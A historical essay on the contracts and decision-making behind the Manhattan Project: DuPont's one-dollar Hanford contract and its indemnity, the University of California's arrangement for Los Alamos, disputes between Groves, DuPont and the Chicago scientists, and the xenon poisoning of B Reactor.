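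The contract covered the design, construction and operation of "a plant for the manufacture of a secret product". It estimated that designing, building and equipping the plant would cost $329.4 million, and that the first year's operation would cost about $45 million. DuPont considered these figures rough because it had made them before finishing the designs. The 1943 memorandum defined the plant as three reactors of 250,000 kilowatts each, and treated the expected output of 450 grams of plutonium a day as a guess. DuPont therefore agreed to try to build and run a particular set of machines, but did not promise any amount of plutonium.

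The government repaid DuPont's direct costs, including the salaries of employees assigned to the work, and paid an allowance for overhead. DuPont calculated the allowance by its normal accounting methods, and outside accountants audited it. Smyth noted that DuPont had to return any part of the allowance it did not spend. Otherwise, a generous allowance could have served as a hidden fee, even though DuPont was declining a profit.

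Groves wrote that Carpenter wanted no fee at all, and that the two sides settled on a dollar "for purely legal reasons". He did not explain those reasons, but two are likely. Federal law had long barred government departments from accepting most voluntary services, partly to stop people from working unasked and then asking Congress for payment. Businessmen who joined wartime agencies often took a salary of a dollar a year because of this rule. The War Department also had clear authority to sign contracts for cost plus a fixed fee, and a token fee kept DuPont's contract in that form. Some accounts add that the dollar served as consideration, the thing of value each side must receive for a contract to bind, but the government's promises to repay hundreds of millions of dollars and cover DuPont's losses would probably have been enough.

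The patent terms were more unusual than they look. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt had directed that the government control the project through patents as far as possible, so most contractors had to give up their main rights in what they invented, though they usually kept some. The Manhattan District's standard clause for companies that combined production with development entitled them to at least the sole licence to use their inventions outside atomic energy. Companies that combined production with research were entitled to a licence that they might have to share. General Electric at first held out for ownership of any invention that was not important to the project.

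DuPont asked for fewer patent rights than the Army was willing to give. According to the Manhattan District, it insisted on keeping no rights in inventions made at Hanford and refused even the routine job of reporting them. Before a DuPont employee signed a patent application, the company wanted a representative of the University of Chicago to state formally that the invention was the employee's rather than someone's at the university. That would have kept DuPont out of arguments with the Chicago scientists over who had invented what. DuPont still wanted to see each application before its employee did.

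The waiver applied only to Hanford, and DuPont accepted the standard clauses in its other contracts with the Manhattan District. At Hanford, the government received a permanent, royalty-free licence to use DuPont's own patents, secret processes and know-how where the company had built them into the plant, but only in that plant and only for national defence. The government could not pass the licence on to a buyer of the plant, and DuPont kept the right to enforce those patents against everyone else. DuPont gave up any claim to atomic energy, but its chemical business stayed as well protected as before.

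### What the indemnity covered

The government indemnified DuPont, meaning it promised to cover the company's losses and legal claims. The contract protected DuPont against any "delay, failure, loss, expense" or damage connected with the work, whatever the cause, including deaths, injuries, property damage and the cost of lawsuits. The government would conduct the defence itself, pay final judgments directly, and pay any settlement that its contracting officer approved. DuPont would have owed nothing even if Hanford had never produced any plutonium.

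The government had to pay unless it could prove that a corporate officer of DuPont, acting within his authority, had directly caused the loss through bad faith or wilful misconduct. The contract defined corporate officers as the chairman of the board, the president and vice-presidents, the secretary and assistant secretaries, and the treasurer and assistant treasurers. That list left out nearly everyone who would make decisions at Hanford. If a shift supervisor had deliberately switched off a safety device and the reactor had exploded, the government would still have had to pay, because a supervisor was not an officer. It would also have had to pay for losses caused by the company president's carelessness, since carelessness is neither bad faith nor wilful misconduct.

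Government officials could not normally have promised this much, because the possible cost had no upper limit and officials may not commit money that Congress has not voted. The Army relied on the First War Powers Act of December 1941, which allowed the President to let departments make contracts without regard to other contracting laws if this would help the war. The Secretary of War formally found that it would, because DuPont would otherwise be unwilling to take the risks or do the work. Even so, the government would presumably have had to ask Congress for more money to pay a very large claim. At DuPont's request, Vannevar Bush also wrote to Roosevelt explaining why the government was accepting these hazards. Roosevelt initialled the letter, and DuPont received a photographic copy.

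Ordinary insurance was not a realistic alternative, as Groves explained in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025). An insurer spreads a large risk among other companies, each of which needs to know what it is insuring, and the Army could not tell that many people. Even with full disclosure, nobody could have estimated the chance of an accident, the damage it might do or how many years might pass before someone fell ill. Groves had in mind the women who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War, whose radium poisoning had taken years to appear.

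Groves's account needs some qualification, because DuPont did have a liability policy. The Manhattan District's insurance history records one from the Travelers Insurance Company that took effect on 3 October 1942, but Travelers seems to have been handling claims with the government's money. When General Electric took over Hanford in 1946 and wanted identical cover, the Manhattan District advanced more than $10 million as collateral, which Travelers was to manage exactly as it had managed DuPont's fund. DuPont's policy also required the company to keep paying $12,000 a year for ten years after it stopped operating the plant. That sum is plausible for keeping a claims office ready for illnesses that develop slowly, but no insurer would have covered a reactor explosion for so little.

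Groves also described a special fund that DuPont controlled, for claims that did not arise from a major catastrophe. The government had to approve each payment, and the fund was meant to last for many years. Groves may have meant the employees' benefit fund in the contract, which the parties justified by the "serious and unusual" hazards of the work, or he may have been describing the Travelers arrangement loosely. The Manhattan District made a separate agreement with the State of Washington to cover ordinary accidents at work, and the state's labour department handled the claims. By the spring of 1946 that scheme had cost a little over $300,000, including administration. The liability claims under the Travelers policy were mostly about cars.

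Other organisations received similar protection, though not always in clear terms. The University of Chicago's contract included the same kind of indemnity, and a clause extended it to subcontractors by tying their agreements to the main contract. DuPont mostly used simple purchase orders with its suppliers. Under such orders, Baker Brothers, a small machine shop in Toledo, Ohio, used its own lathes to machine most of the first 100 tons of uranium fuel for the Clinton reactor. The Aerospace Corporation concluded that the protection for DuPont's suppliers was only implied. Baker Brothers therefore had a weaker written claim on the government than DuPont, although it knew far less about the danger.

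### Sixty-seven cents

According to a popular story, DuPont received only 67 cents of its one-dollar fee, or 68 in some tellings, because it finished building Hanford ahead of schedule.

Groves remembered it differently. He wrote that the government paid the whole dollar soon after the Japanese surrender, and that its auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract still had time to run. DuPont's officers found this very funny. On this account, the auditors' request had nothing to do with construction finishing early. DuPont had finished building the reactors but kept operating the plant until General Electric replaced it on 1 September 1946.

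TIME gave a third version in 1950, reporting that the government had paid the dollar only the month before because the contract had taken so long to terminate. This conflicts with Groves's date, but both accounts could be right if the auditors cancelled the early payment and left the matter open until the government closed the contract. Groves recorded that the government asked for the 33 cents, but not that DuPont sent it. TIME is the better guide to the outcome because it was reporting a recent event, whereas Groves published his memoir in 1962. DuPont most likely received its full dollar, several years late. If it had returned the 33 cents as the auditors asked, it would have had only 67 cents for a while.

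### Did DuPont work for nothing?

DuPont clearly gave up a fee. At Stone and Webster's Oak Ridge rate of 0.84 percent of estimated cost, the fee on Hanford's $350 million would have been about $2.9 million. That rate covered only engineering and construction, and DuPont also operated Hanford for about two years after the first reactor started in September 1944. At the $75,000 a month Carbide received for running K-25, those two years would have added about $1.8 million. A normal fee for the whole job might therefore have been between $4 million and $5 million, though wartime taxes on profits would have taken much of it.

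The government covered DuPont's wages, materials and overhead, so the company's main contribution was the time of people it could have used elsewhere. Groueff had heard that 500 or 600 people worked on the design in Wilmington alone. Many of them would otherwise have worked on other government plants during the war, presumably for ordinary fees, so the fee DuPont gave up is probably a fair measure of much of this contribution. That measure leaves out the strain that losing so many senior engineers at once put on the rest of the company. General Electric was keen to take over Hanford after the war, and DuPont was happy to let it, which suggests that DuPont's managers did not see the work as a prize.

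DuPont did learn things that no other company knew, because its engineers had designed the world's first large reactors and the first plant to process their fuel. Greenewalt, who had been the link between the Chicago scientists and the company's designers, was DuPont's president from 1948 to 1962, according to Hagley, the library that holds his papers. But he was already a rising engineer and was also Irénée du Pont Jr.'s brother-in-law, so his work on Hanford was only part of the reason he became president. The experience was hard to sell because DuPont had waived the patents, the processes were secret, and the government was the only customer. In 1950 the government asked DuPont to build another plant, and the company again asked for a fee of one dollar.

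The benefit to DuPont's reputation was probably worth more. Nobody could plausibly accuse the company of profiteering from the bomb when it had earned one dollar and owned none of the inventions. But this protected it against only one kind of criticism. By 1950 the Justice Department had three suits under way to break up parts of the company. TIME reported that DuPont was still worried about the "merchant of death" label, and its managers evidently thought they might need the same protection again.

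The indemnity is harder to value. It was worth a great deal to DuPont, but only because taking the job had exposed the company to Hanford's risks, so it is misleading to count it as payment. It kept DuPont from ending up worse off than if it had refused. The government did eventually have to honour it. The Spokesman-Review put the cost of defending Hanford's contractors against later lawsuits at more than $60 million. That is closer to DuPont's lost fee than it first appears, because prices had risen roughly tenfold since the war and the bill also covered General Electric. Most of the indemnity's value was protection against an explosion, which never happened.

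DuPont may not have had to give up a normal fee to get the indemnity. In the final contract, the parties gave the one-dollar fee as a reason for the indemnity, along with the unpredictable hazards, and Carpenter connected the two when he looked back. But the indemnity clause in the letter contract was based only on the hazards and the abnormal conditions of wartime. Groves also recalled that the Army had to prepare a new letter of intent after Carpenter turned down any profit. This suggests that an earlier draft had included a normal fee, and that the Army had been willing to pay DuPont and protect it as well. Refusing the fee made the indemnity easier to defend in public, which was a good enough reason for a company with DuPont's history to refuse it.

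## The University of California's contract for Los Alamos

The University of California employed the scientists who designed the atomic bombs at Los Alamos. It bought most of their equipment and took no profit. For most of 1943, the officials who ran the University did not know what the laboratory was for. By the time they signed the contract, W-7405-eng-36, in April 1943, Groves had chosen the director and the site, and the first scientists had arrived.

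### Civilians or officers

Groves wanted a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Berkeley physicist he had picked as director, at first agreed. But most of the people Oppenheimer needed were already doing war research as civilians, usually for universities under OSRD contracts, and could turn him down.

On 30 January 1943 Oppenheimer met some of them at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Robert Bacher, a physicist then working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked who would have final authority over the laboratory. Bacher recalled that it took some time to get an answer, and that he and the others were "horrified" to learn that they would be Army officers (Seidel 1993, *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*). I. I. Rabi, the deputy director of the MIT laboratory, objected too. They expected military control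 to cause friction and damage morale, but their main argument was that the whole laboratory would have to follow a superior officer's instructions on any question, and the scientists would lose their independence.

Oppenheimer passed this on to James Conant, the president of Harvard and Groves's scientific adviser. He warned Conant that the MIT group would stay away unless Groves gave in, and that others who had already agreed to come might change their minds.

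The two sides compromised. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943), dated 25 February, divided the laboratory's work into two periods. During the first, for experimental studies, the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis" under a contract between the War Department and the University of California. During the second, when the work involved large-scale experiments with dangerous materials, the scientists and engineers would be commissioned officers. This would not happen before 1 January 1944, and no civilian would have to accept a commission. Oppenheimer could show the letter to people he was trying to recruit.

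Bacher agreed to lead the experimental physics division but submitted a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and served as a consultant. Of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit, only 15 came, though some of the others were kept away by employers who refused to release them. The Manhattan District dropped the plan for a second, military period because the problems it had expected with a civilian laboratory did not appear. Going ahead would also have meant losing Bacher, and perhaps others, in the middle of the work.

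The Army was drafting the young technical people the laboratory needed, so from the end of 1943 the District assigned trained enlisted men to Los Alamos. Their experience supports part of the scientists' case. Research groups worked long, irregular hours that clashed with barracks duties. Promotion was the only material reward for good technical work, but the unit's military commander decided it, and for several months he and the laboratory had no settled policy on it. As officers, Bacher and Rabi would probably have had an easier time than these enlisted men.

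### Why California

As a civilian laboratory, Los Alamos needed a civilian employer, and the University of California was the obvious choice. Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence both taught there, and Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley was developing the magnetic process for Y-12 under contracts worth millions of dollars.

The University had also managed secret work away from its campuses. Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, describes an underwater sound laboratory in San Diego that the University ran for the OSRD with about 600 employees. Robert Underhill, the secretary of the University's governing board, the Regents, had set up a committee on secret defence work in November 1940. He managed the University's finances and negotiated the Los Alamos contract.

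### Three months of negotiation

Historians date the start of the arrangement differently. Wellerstein (2012), in *Insuring the Bomb (1944)*, writes that in December 1942, at the insistence of Oppenheimer and Lawrence, the University agreed to manage a laboratory without knowing which state it was in. Seidel starts with a letter from the OSRD on 23 January 1943. Both may be right, since the people who set up Los Alamos often made agreements orally to keep them secret, as the Manhattan District noted in its history of the town.

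The OSRD's letter offered $150,000 for "certain investigations to be directed by Dr. J. R. Oppenheimer" between January and July. Underhill assumed this was another research contract like those at Berkeley and accepted it on 10 February. He knew only that the work would be outside California.

Three days later Underhill met Groves and Oppenheimer to discuss a longer contract. *UC's first contract to operate the Laboratory* (Seidel, 2006) gives the fullest account of what followed. Underhill discovered that Oppenheimer had already hired D. P. Mitchell of Columbia to run purchasing and was about to hire a business manager. He rejected the manager because he wanted someone who understood how a university worked. He later complained that the University was apparently meant to be "almost a straw man in the proceedings", and said it had never agreed to this. Groves's side told him that the laboratory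 would never have more than 250 people or spend more than $7.5 million a year. The spending limit was about 29 times the annual spending rate in the OSRD's letter.

On 20 February, at another meeting in the Biltmore, Underhill learned that the contract would be with the Army rather than the OSRD. He suggested finding another university. The group briefly discussed the California Institute of Technology, where Oppenheimer had also taught, but the Army was not interested. Underhill said that his university would be perfectly satisfied to let someone else do it, and left. The next day Oppenheimer caught up with him outside Grand Central Station and told him that everyone still wanted California. Underhill met Groves in Washington on 22 February and agreed.

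He signed the Army's letter of intent on 3 March. The detailed negotiations ran from 15 to 20 April, which probably explains why some accounts date the signing of the contract to 15 April. The parties most likely signed it on 20 April. Los Alamos Science (2003), the laboratory's magazine, gives that date for the signing, and the Manhattan District gives it as the date the contract took effect. The parties backdated the contract's coverage to 1 January, so it replaced the OSRD's letter from the beginning.

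### The financial terms

Groves and Conant had promised conditions much like those of a normal OSRD contract, and Underhill obtained them. The government repaid the University's costs and paid it an overhead allowance but no fee. *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018) describes the principle the University later applied to all its government laboratories as "no gain/no loss".

The University could still have gained from the overhead allowance. It had charged 50 percent for overhead on its earlier OSRD contracts, until the rate fell to 30 percent in the spring of 1942. Some Regents thought no corporation would accept so little. An accounting study then found that the University had received $2.5 million more than its expected overhead costs. The University could put half of this towards pensions, and it returned the rest to the government. The rate for Los Alamos may have been different, since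 the Army provided the buildings and utilities there.

Underhill tried to pass the contract to another university, which suggests that he saw little financial advantage in it. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes the University's acceptance as purely a patriotic gesture. The University's behavior in 1943 fits that description, although Lawrence and Oppenheimer also had strong professional reasons for wanting the laboratory to succeed.

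### Who did what at Los Alamos

| Function | Responsible |
|---|---|
| Employing and paying the civilian staff | University of California |
| Buying equipment and supplies | The University's office in Los Angeles, at the laboratory's request |
| Approving salary policy and supervising purchases | The Army's contracting officer, also in Los Angeles |
| Owning the site, running the town and guarding it | The Army, through a commanding officer who reported to Groves |
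| Directing the research and keeping civilians to the secrecy rules | Oppenheimer, who reported to Groves and consulted Conant |

The University insisted that its own staff handle purchases and payments. A scientist who needed equipment sent a request to Mitchell's procurement office at Los Alamos, which checked the specification and forwarded the request to Los Angeles. A University buyer there placed the order or passed it to a branch office in New York or Chicago. The supplier shipped the goods to a warehouse in Los Angeles or Chicago, where workers removed the labels and sent the goods on to New Mexico. The buyers could not visit the laboratory or know what the goods were for, so Mitchell's staff had to make sure the specifications were clear without that knowledge.

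The three purchasing offices had about 300 employees at their peak. In an average month they spent about $400,000 on some 6,000 items. In May 1945, as the laboratory prepared for the test explosion, they spent more than $1 million on over 10,000 items. Uranium, plutonium, guns, high explosives and parts for the finished bombs came through other channels.

J. A. D. Muncy, the University's business manager at Los Alamos, prepared the payroll there. The Los Angeles office wrote the monthly cheques and posted them to the employees' own banks, so that no bank in Santa Fe would have a list of the scientists. The monthly payroll grew from about $50,000 in June 1943 to $175,000 two years later, when hourly workers were earning another $130,000. Because they were University employees, staff in New Mexico had to join California's state retirement system after six months.

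The Army was responsible for housing, but the houses were not ready when the first scientists arrived. The University therefore ran five guest ranches near Santa Fe for two months in the spring of 1943 and charged the residents what they would have paid at Los Alamos. It also handled the money for the town's schools. The government paid for both.

Salaries caused the most trouble, because the University, the Army and the laboratory all helped set them. The laboratory paid some scientists on an OSRD scale based on their degrees and years of experience. Others kept their previous rate of pay under a rule of "no loss no gain", so a professor who had earned $4,000 for a ten-month academic year would get $4,800 for twelve months. Technicians earned the market rate, which was often more than a young physicist received.

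In June 1943 the laboratory's personnel director, D. L. Hughes, proposed a pay scale with regular increases. The University and the Manhattan District both had to approve it, and did so only in February 1944. Until then the laboratory had no system of promotion. The Army's contracting officer, Lieutenant Colonel S. L. Stewart, could still veto individual salaries after that, though he worked in Los Angeles and knew the laboratory only in general terms. Hughes's successor, C. D. Shane, took the job in the summer of 1944 on the understanding that Stewart would intervene only to enforce federal salary rules.

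David Hawkins, who wrote the Manhattan District's history of the laboratory, traced these problems partly to the kind of contractor the Army had chosen. A large company, or a university working in its own buildings, would have brought an established organisation. California's administrators were far from the laboratory's daily problems, and Los Alamos had to build a personnel office while it was hiring.

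### Insuring an unknown laboratory

The Regents worried about being liable for a project outside California, and their finance committee told Underhill to investigate. He also had to buy insurance, and for that he needed to know at least which state the project was in, since each state had its own rules on compensation for injured workers. In February 1943, according to Wellerstein, he finally got the Army to tell him it was New Mexico.

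That was enough for ordinary accidents. The University provided the compensation that New Mexico law required, and claims came to only $18,000 by the end of 1945. Two-thirds of that was for two labourers who died in a motor accident.

The unusual hazards were harder to insure because Underhill did not know what they were. In November 1943 Lawrence told him privately that Los Alamos was designing an atomic bomb. Wellerstein suggests that Lawrence hoped Underhill would be less cautious about money once he understood how important the work was. Underhill was not allowed to tell the Regents. Nobody told the University's president, Robert Sproul, who later got into trouble for speculating in public that the project was building a death ray.

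Early in 1944 Groves sent Oppenheimer a list of hazards that he allowed him to describe to Underhill. It covered radiation from radioactive materials and high-voltage machines, explosions, and poisoning by uranium compounds, fluorine or hydrofluoric acid. Groves did not name the site, but Wellerstein thinks it was Los Alamos. Groves also did not name plutonium, although the laboratory was about to receive its first significant quantities, but "radioactive materials" would have covered it without revealing it.

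The laboratory's first accident policy, from the Fidelity and Casualty Company, was standard for OSRD projects. In September 1943 the Manhattan District replaced it with a policy from the Sun Indemnity Company that included extra-hazardous work. Neither policy dealt properly with radiation injuries, which might not appear for 10 or 15 years. The danger became more obvious in August 1944, when a small chemical explosion threw plutonium into a chemist's face. Plutonium settles in bone, where its radiation may cause cancer. If the chemist had fallen ill in 1955, he might have had great difficulty claiming on a wartime accident policy.

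The government eventually deposited $1 million with the University for such cases. With the government's consent, the University could pay up to $10,000 for an injury caused by one of the hazards on a secret list. The fund could pay the maximum to only 100 people, and the laboratory had long since outgrown the 250 employees Underhill had heard about. Hawkins thought the fund solved only part of the problem, but the University could use the money years later, when an insurance policy might have expired.

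The fund gave the University much narrower protection than DuPont's indemnity. To be covered for a major accident, the University would have needed a similar promise from the government. Underhill probably obtained one, as the University of Chicago had, since he was negotiating with the same Army office and was at least as worried about liability. Smaller losses could be treated as a cost of the work. After the test explosion, Muncy's office used its emergency purchase fund to buy 88 cows that had apparently suffered radiation burns.

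### Did the University operate the laboratory?

Seidel concludes that the University operated Los Alamos "only nominally", providing purchasing and personnel services but not directing the work. Much of the wartime evidence supports him. Groves chose the director, and the University had nobody on the site with authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the commanding officer's. Hawkins wrote that the security rules kept the University's officers out of discussions of technical and administrative policy. He had come to Los Alamos from the University, so he had no obvious reason to play down its role.

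Underhill said much the same in 1947, when he wanted everyone to understand that "we are simply lending a name and holding things together". He was trying to limit the University's responsibilities, so he had a reason to make its part sound small. In 1970 a committee of professors at the University called it a "benevolent absentee landlord" in a report that Pelfrey quotes. The government owned the property, so the University was closer to an absentee manager.

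But the university did more than lend its name. Besides the 300 people in its purchasing offices, it had about 70 accounting staff in Los Angeles and another 15 in the business office at Los Alamos. Its Berkeley library lent the laboratory's scientists nearly all the rare, out-of-print books they wanted. According to the Department of Energy's *Records Series Descriptions*, Underhill's files contain papers on overtime pay, insurance and hazardous work, which are normal concerns of an employer. He had also won some arguments over the choice of business manager and the control of purchasing.

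The presence of Berkeley scientists is weaker evidence that the University was in charge. Oppenheimer and several of his senior colleagues were on its faculty, and the University relied on their judgement that the work was proper and important. But at Los Alamos they answered to Groves rather than to Sproul.

Los Alamos was government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). The University of California employed the staff but managed only the business side, whereas DuPont also ran the technical work at Hanford. If the California Institute of Technology had taken the Los Alamos contract in February 1943, the laboratory would have had the same director and site, and probably most of the same physicists. Purchasing might have started more slowly, since the laboratory bought its first supplies through Berkeley. Without DuPont, Hanford would have lost the engineers who were designing the plant.

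Even so, the Army needed a university to hold the contract. It could have hired its own buyers and payroll clerks, but it had already found that leading physicists did not want to work for the Army. The University's contract let Oppenheimer offer them civilian jobs with the kind of employer they already knew.

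## Who decided what: Groves, the contractors and the scientists

At Hanford and Oak Ridge, the Army decided what the plants would make, where they would be built and when they had to be ready. The contractors made most of the decisions about how to build and run them, and the university laboratories supplied the physics and chemistry. Los Alamos was different because its director answered directly to Groves.

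| Decision | Who made it | Who else had a say |
|---|---|---|
| Which processes to build, and in what order | Military Policy Committee, on advice from Groves and Conant | The OSRD's scientific committee |
| Sites | Groves | Army and DuPont engineers; the Secretary of War authorised Hanford's land purchase |
| Schedules, priority ratings and security clearances | Groves and the Manhattan District | Other federal agencies |
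| Detailed design | The contractor | The laboratory reviewed it and the Army accepted it |
| Construction, hiring and purchasing | The contractor | The District approved subcontracts and higher salaries |
| Physics and chemistry | The laboratory | The contractor asked questions and requested tests |

The biggest choices came early. According to Atomic Archive, on 12 November 1942 the Military Policy Committee cancelled the centrifuge, one of four ways of making bomb material, and moved the other three straight to full scale. It ranked gaseous diffusion, the process for K-25, below Y-12's magnets and the first plutonium reactor.

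Groves chose Hanford after hearing conflicting advice. Eugene Wigner, who led the Met Lab's theoretical physicists, thought reactors could safely be built on the Potomac near Washington. Carpenter, DuPont's president, worried that even Oak Ridge was too close to Knoxville, 20 miles away. Groves took the cautious side. In late December 1942 he sent an Army officer and two DuPont engineers to look at sites in the West, and he approved Hanford after visiting it on 16 January 1943.

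According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, DuPont would recommend a design, the University of Chicago would concur, and the government would accept it. DuPont was not to act on a major technical decision until the university had agreed, which gave its Met Lab a formal veto. The rule also protected DuPont, which could show that people who understood nuclear physics had approved its plans.

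The Army decided how many reactors to build, though it relied on DuPont's figures. The original plan was for four. The government told DuPont that it needed plutonium in lots of 15 to 18 kilograms, and DuPont drew up a tentative schedule showing how soon one, two, three or four reactors could produce each lot. The Army's contracting officer then ordered three.

DuPont's *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945) shows how the division of responsibility worked on a smaller matter, the uranium fuel slugs. Each slug was a short cylinder of uranium sealed in an aluminium can. The Army obtained the uranium and delivered it to the workshops as cast billets. The Met Lab set the basic design and the required quality, and DuPont chose and managed the workshops.

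DuPont could challenge the laboratory's instructions. The Met Lab at first told the workshops to store uranium in separate stacks of no more than five tons, in case a larger stack started a chain reaction. The workshops and the shipping company found this a hardship, so DuPont asked for a test. The Met Lab found no danger, and the limit was dropped. DuPont also had to arrange any action required by the laboratory's findings. When the Met Lab reported too much uranium dust at Revere Copper and Brass in Detroit, DuPont sent a ventilation engineer.

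DuPont had less freedom over what Hanford produced. Oppenheimer needed polonium, a radioactive element that helped start the explosion in the bomb, and wanted Hanford to make some. Greenewalt, DuPont's link with the Chicago scientists, disliked the distraction and objected in writing. DuPont made the polonium anyway. By May 1945 the operators had loaded 264 slugs of bismuth, which turns into polonium in a reactor. Greenewalt did get Los Alamos to do the refining.

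Groves lost some arguments over things that mattered less to him. He did not want shop windows in Richland, the town DuPont was building for Hanford's staff, because he thought they would encourage impulse buying. He also wanted the houses close together so that people could walk. The architect, Albin Pehrson, largely got his way on both because his client was DuPont rather than the Army, but he still had to send Groves figures to justify each additional shop.

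### The Army's staff

The District supervised its contractors through officers called area engineers. Each had a staff much smaller than the workforce it oversaw, as in the New York office that supervised Kellex. At Hanford the area engineer was Franklin Matthias, a lieutenant colonel who had worked for Groves on the Pentagon. Matthias and Gilbert Church, who became DuPont's construction manager, were two of the three men who had surveyed the sites. Groves had sent them together partly to see whether they could get along.

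Matthias had authority over both civilian and military operations at Hanford, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders Franklin Thompson Matthias*, but DuPont's managers gave the workforce its daily orders. Hanford was too remote for Matthias to refer everyday questions to the District's headquarters in Tennessee, so he settled many of them with Church. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Colonel Franklin Matthias's Interview (1986)*, he recalled that a senior DuPont engineer once telephoned Groves to say the two men were having a big argument. Groves replied that if they never argued, "neither of them are worth a damn".

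Much of the area engineer's work was getting things from the rest of the government. The Manhattan District's history of Hanford's construction (1946) describes a section of Matthias's office that handled priority ratings and all purchases from military and other government agencies. Another section bought whatever the government could get faster than DuPont. A separate area engineer's office in Wilmington, where DuPont had its headquarters, worked to speed up the design and purchase of process equipment, and a liaison office in Washington dealt mainly with priorities. The government placed about 7,200 purchase orders for Hanford's construction and DuPont about 47,000, so the Army placed roughly 13 percent of the orders.

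Matthias also dealt with disputes that DuPont's suppliers could not settle. In 1944 an Oregon company was making prefabricated houses for Richland and had hired a Chicago firm to haul them. The lorry drivers' union objected, and the arrangement broke a wartime rule that favoured local drivers. Matthias moved the houses by rail, which cost more, and reached a settlement with the union. He could not persuade the federal transport regulators, who made the company hire a more expensive local haulier.

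### The revolt in Chicago

The Chicago scientists had no formal power over the choice of contractor. In the summer of 1942 Colonel James Marshall, the District's first commander, picked Stone and Webster to build the plutonium plants. The Met Lab's scientists rebelled in early September. Most of them thought the company's representatives were intellectually weak and too inexperienced for the job.

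Smyth does not mention a revolt. He gives only the official reason for the change, which is that the work had outgrown a single company. Both explanations are probably true. Smyth was writing for publication in 1945 and had good reason to be polite about a company that had just built Y-12.

Groves took command later in September. The scientists got rid of Stone and Webster because he agreed with them, but he could also overrule them. He turned down their offer to design and build the plant themselves and gave the job to DuPont, a much stronger company that was more likely to insist on doing things its own way.

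Greenewalt was soon exasperated with Chicago. On 28 December he noted that there was no operating manual, no way of unloading the reactor and no clear idea of what DuPont was supposed to do. He thought the Chicago group should be small and advisory, and that the physicists had too much control over DuPont's engineers. The physicists feared that engineers who did not understand the theory would get some small detail fatally wrong.

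By the summer of 1943 Wigner was offering to resign. He accused DuPont of trying to monopolise the new industry, ignoring his advice and taking two months longer than necessary to accept water cooling. Compton, the Met Lab's director, answered him charge by charge and told him his hostility rested on false beliefs. He also advised Greenewalt not to take the threat to resign too seriously.

The quarrel was at its worst over heavy water, which is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Hanford's designers had chosen graphite, but heavy water would also work. Wigner's group wanted to start on a heavy-water reactor in case graphite failed, while DuPont wanted to wait until a graphite reactor had run.

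In August 1943 Groves gave a committee 33 questions about the heavy-water plan, including what kind of contractor should do the work. Scientists aired their complaints at the hearings. Wigner said DuPont had delayed the project by four months, and asked for another engineering company that would share responsibility more evenly. Whitaker, the director of Clinton Laboratories, said he had worked well with DuPont and would use it again. Greenewalt and his superior, Roger Williams, did not want to lose people from the graphite reactors to a backup plan.

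The committee praised DuPont but recommended that a different contractor develop heavy-water reactors, up to full-sized ones at Hanford. Groves sided with DuPont and approved only a small experimental reactor near Chicago, because he wanted plutonium as soon as possible from the design already under way. If the graphite reactors had failed, there would have been no full-scale heavy-water plant to replace them.

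Wigner's figure of four months can't be checked, because DuPont didn't build Hanford his way. He may have been partly right about DuPont's caution. The company insisted on machining the graphite blocks to within five thousandths of an inch, and both Wigner and Fermi thought its standards were slowing the work. Matthias supported DuPont. Groves asked the physicist Richard Tolman for an outside opinion. Tolman found that DuPont had already relaxed its standards in several places, and he recommended that it look for other places to do so.

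Wigner stayed at the Met Lab. The scientists could threaten to leave, and Groves could not easily replace them, but by mid-1943 they had given DuPont most of the theory it needed.

### From helium to water

A reactor that makes plutonium in quantity also makes an enormous amount of heat. In November 1942 the Met Lab's first choice for cooling it was helium gas, because helium hardly absorbs neutrons. Water does absorb them, and a chain reaction stops unless each neutron produces on average at least one more.

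Fermi's experiment of 2 December made water cooling look more practical. He had planned to stack 76 layers of graphite but needed only 57, partly because the graphite was better and the uranium purer than he had expected. This suggested that a reactor could lose some neutrons to cooling water and still run. Wigner's group, which had favoured water almost from the beginning, finished a report on a water-cooled plant on 9 January 1943.

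DuPont had at first accepted helium as the coolant, and Smyth lists several reasons why it changed its mind. High-pressure gas might leak and carry radioactive impurities, and the plant would need a great deal of helium and large blowers that were hard to get quickly. The uranium would also be difficult to load and unload, and each kilogram would yield relatively little power. Water made the reactor more complicated and might corrode the aluminium tubes, but on 16 February Greenewalt accepted Wigner's basic water-cooled design.

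DuPont had the formal power to recommend a coolant, and the Met Lab and the Army both had to agree. DuPont's recommendation prevailed. The company had adopted Wigner's idea over his own laboratory's first choice, mostly for practical reasons involving pumps, leaks and supplies, which its engineers were well placed to judge. Fermi's result had removed the main physics objection to the idea.

DuPont took 38 days to accept Wigner's report, and during that time it was also planning the pilot plant and recruiting staff. When Wigner complained about the delay, he may have been counting from the date when he thought the answer was already obvious. Some of the people who had worked on the helium design adapted it to use air, and DuPont built it at Clinton as the pilot reactor, so the helium work was not entirely wasted.

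### Xenon at B Reactor

The 1943 memorandum described about 1,500 tubes in each Hanford reactor to carry the uranium slugs and cooling water. DuPont built each reactor with 2,004. Greenewalt insisted on the extra tubes as a margin for unforeseen needs. The Chicago scientists objected because they thought such caution only caused delay. DuPont prevailed because it was responsible for detailed design.

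B Reactor, the first of the three, started its chain reaction on 26 September 1944. Its designers intended it to run at 250 megawatts. The operators held it at 0.2 megawatts shortly after midnight and then raised it to 9. The reaction weakened and then stopped.

An Army captain at Hanford recorded six possible causes on 27 September, including a water leak and air in the helium around the graphite. The operators ruled these out, and the reactor did the same thing again the next day. By 30 September someone at Hanford had suggested that the reactor was poisoning itself.

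The poison was xenon-135. When uranium atoms split, some of the fragments decay within hours into this gas, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. As B's power rose, xenon built up until too few neutrons were left to sustain the reaction. Half of any xenon-135 decays in about nine hours, so the reactor recovered after a shutdown and then failed again. Walter Zinn confirmed the explanation on 3 October with the small reactor near Chicago, the only heavy-water reactor Groves had approved.

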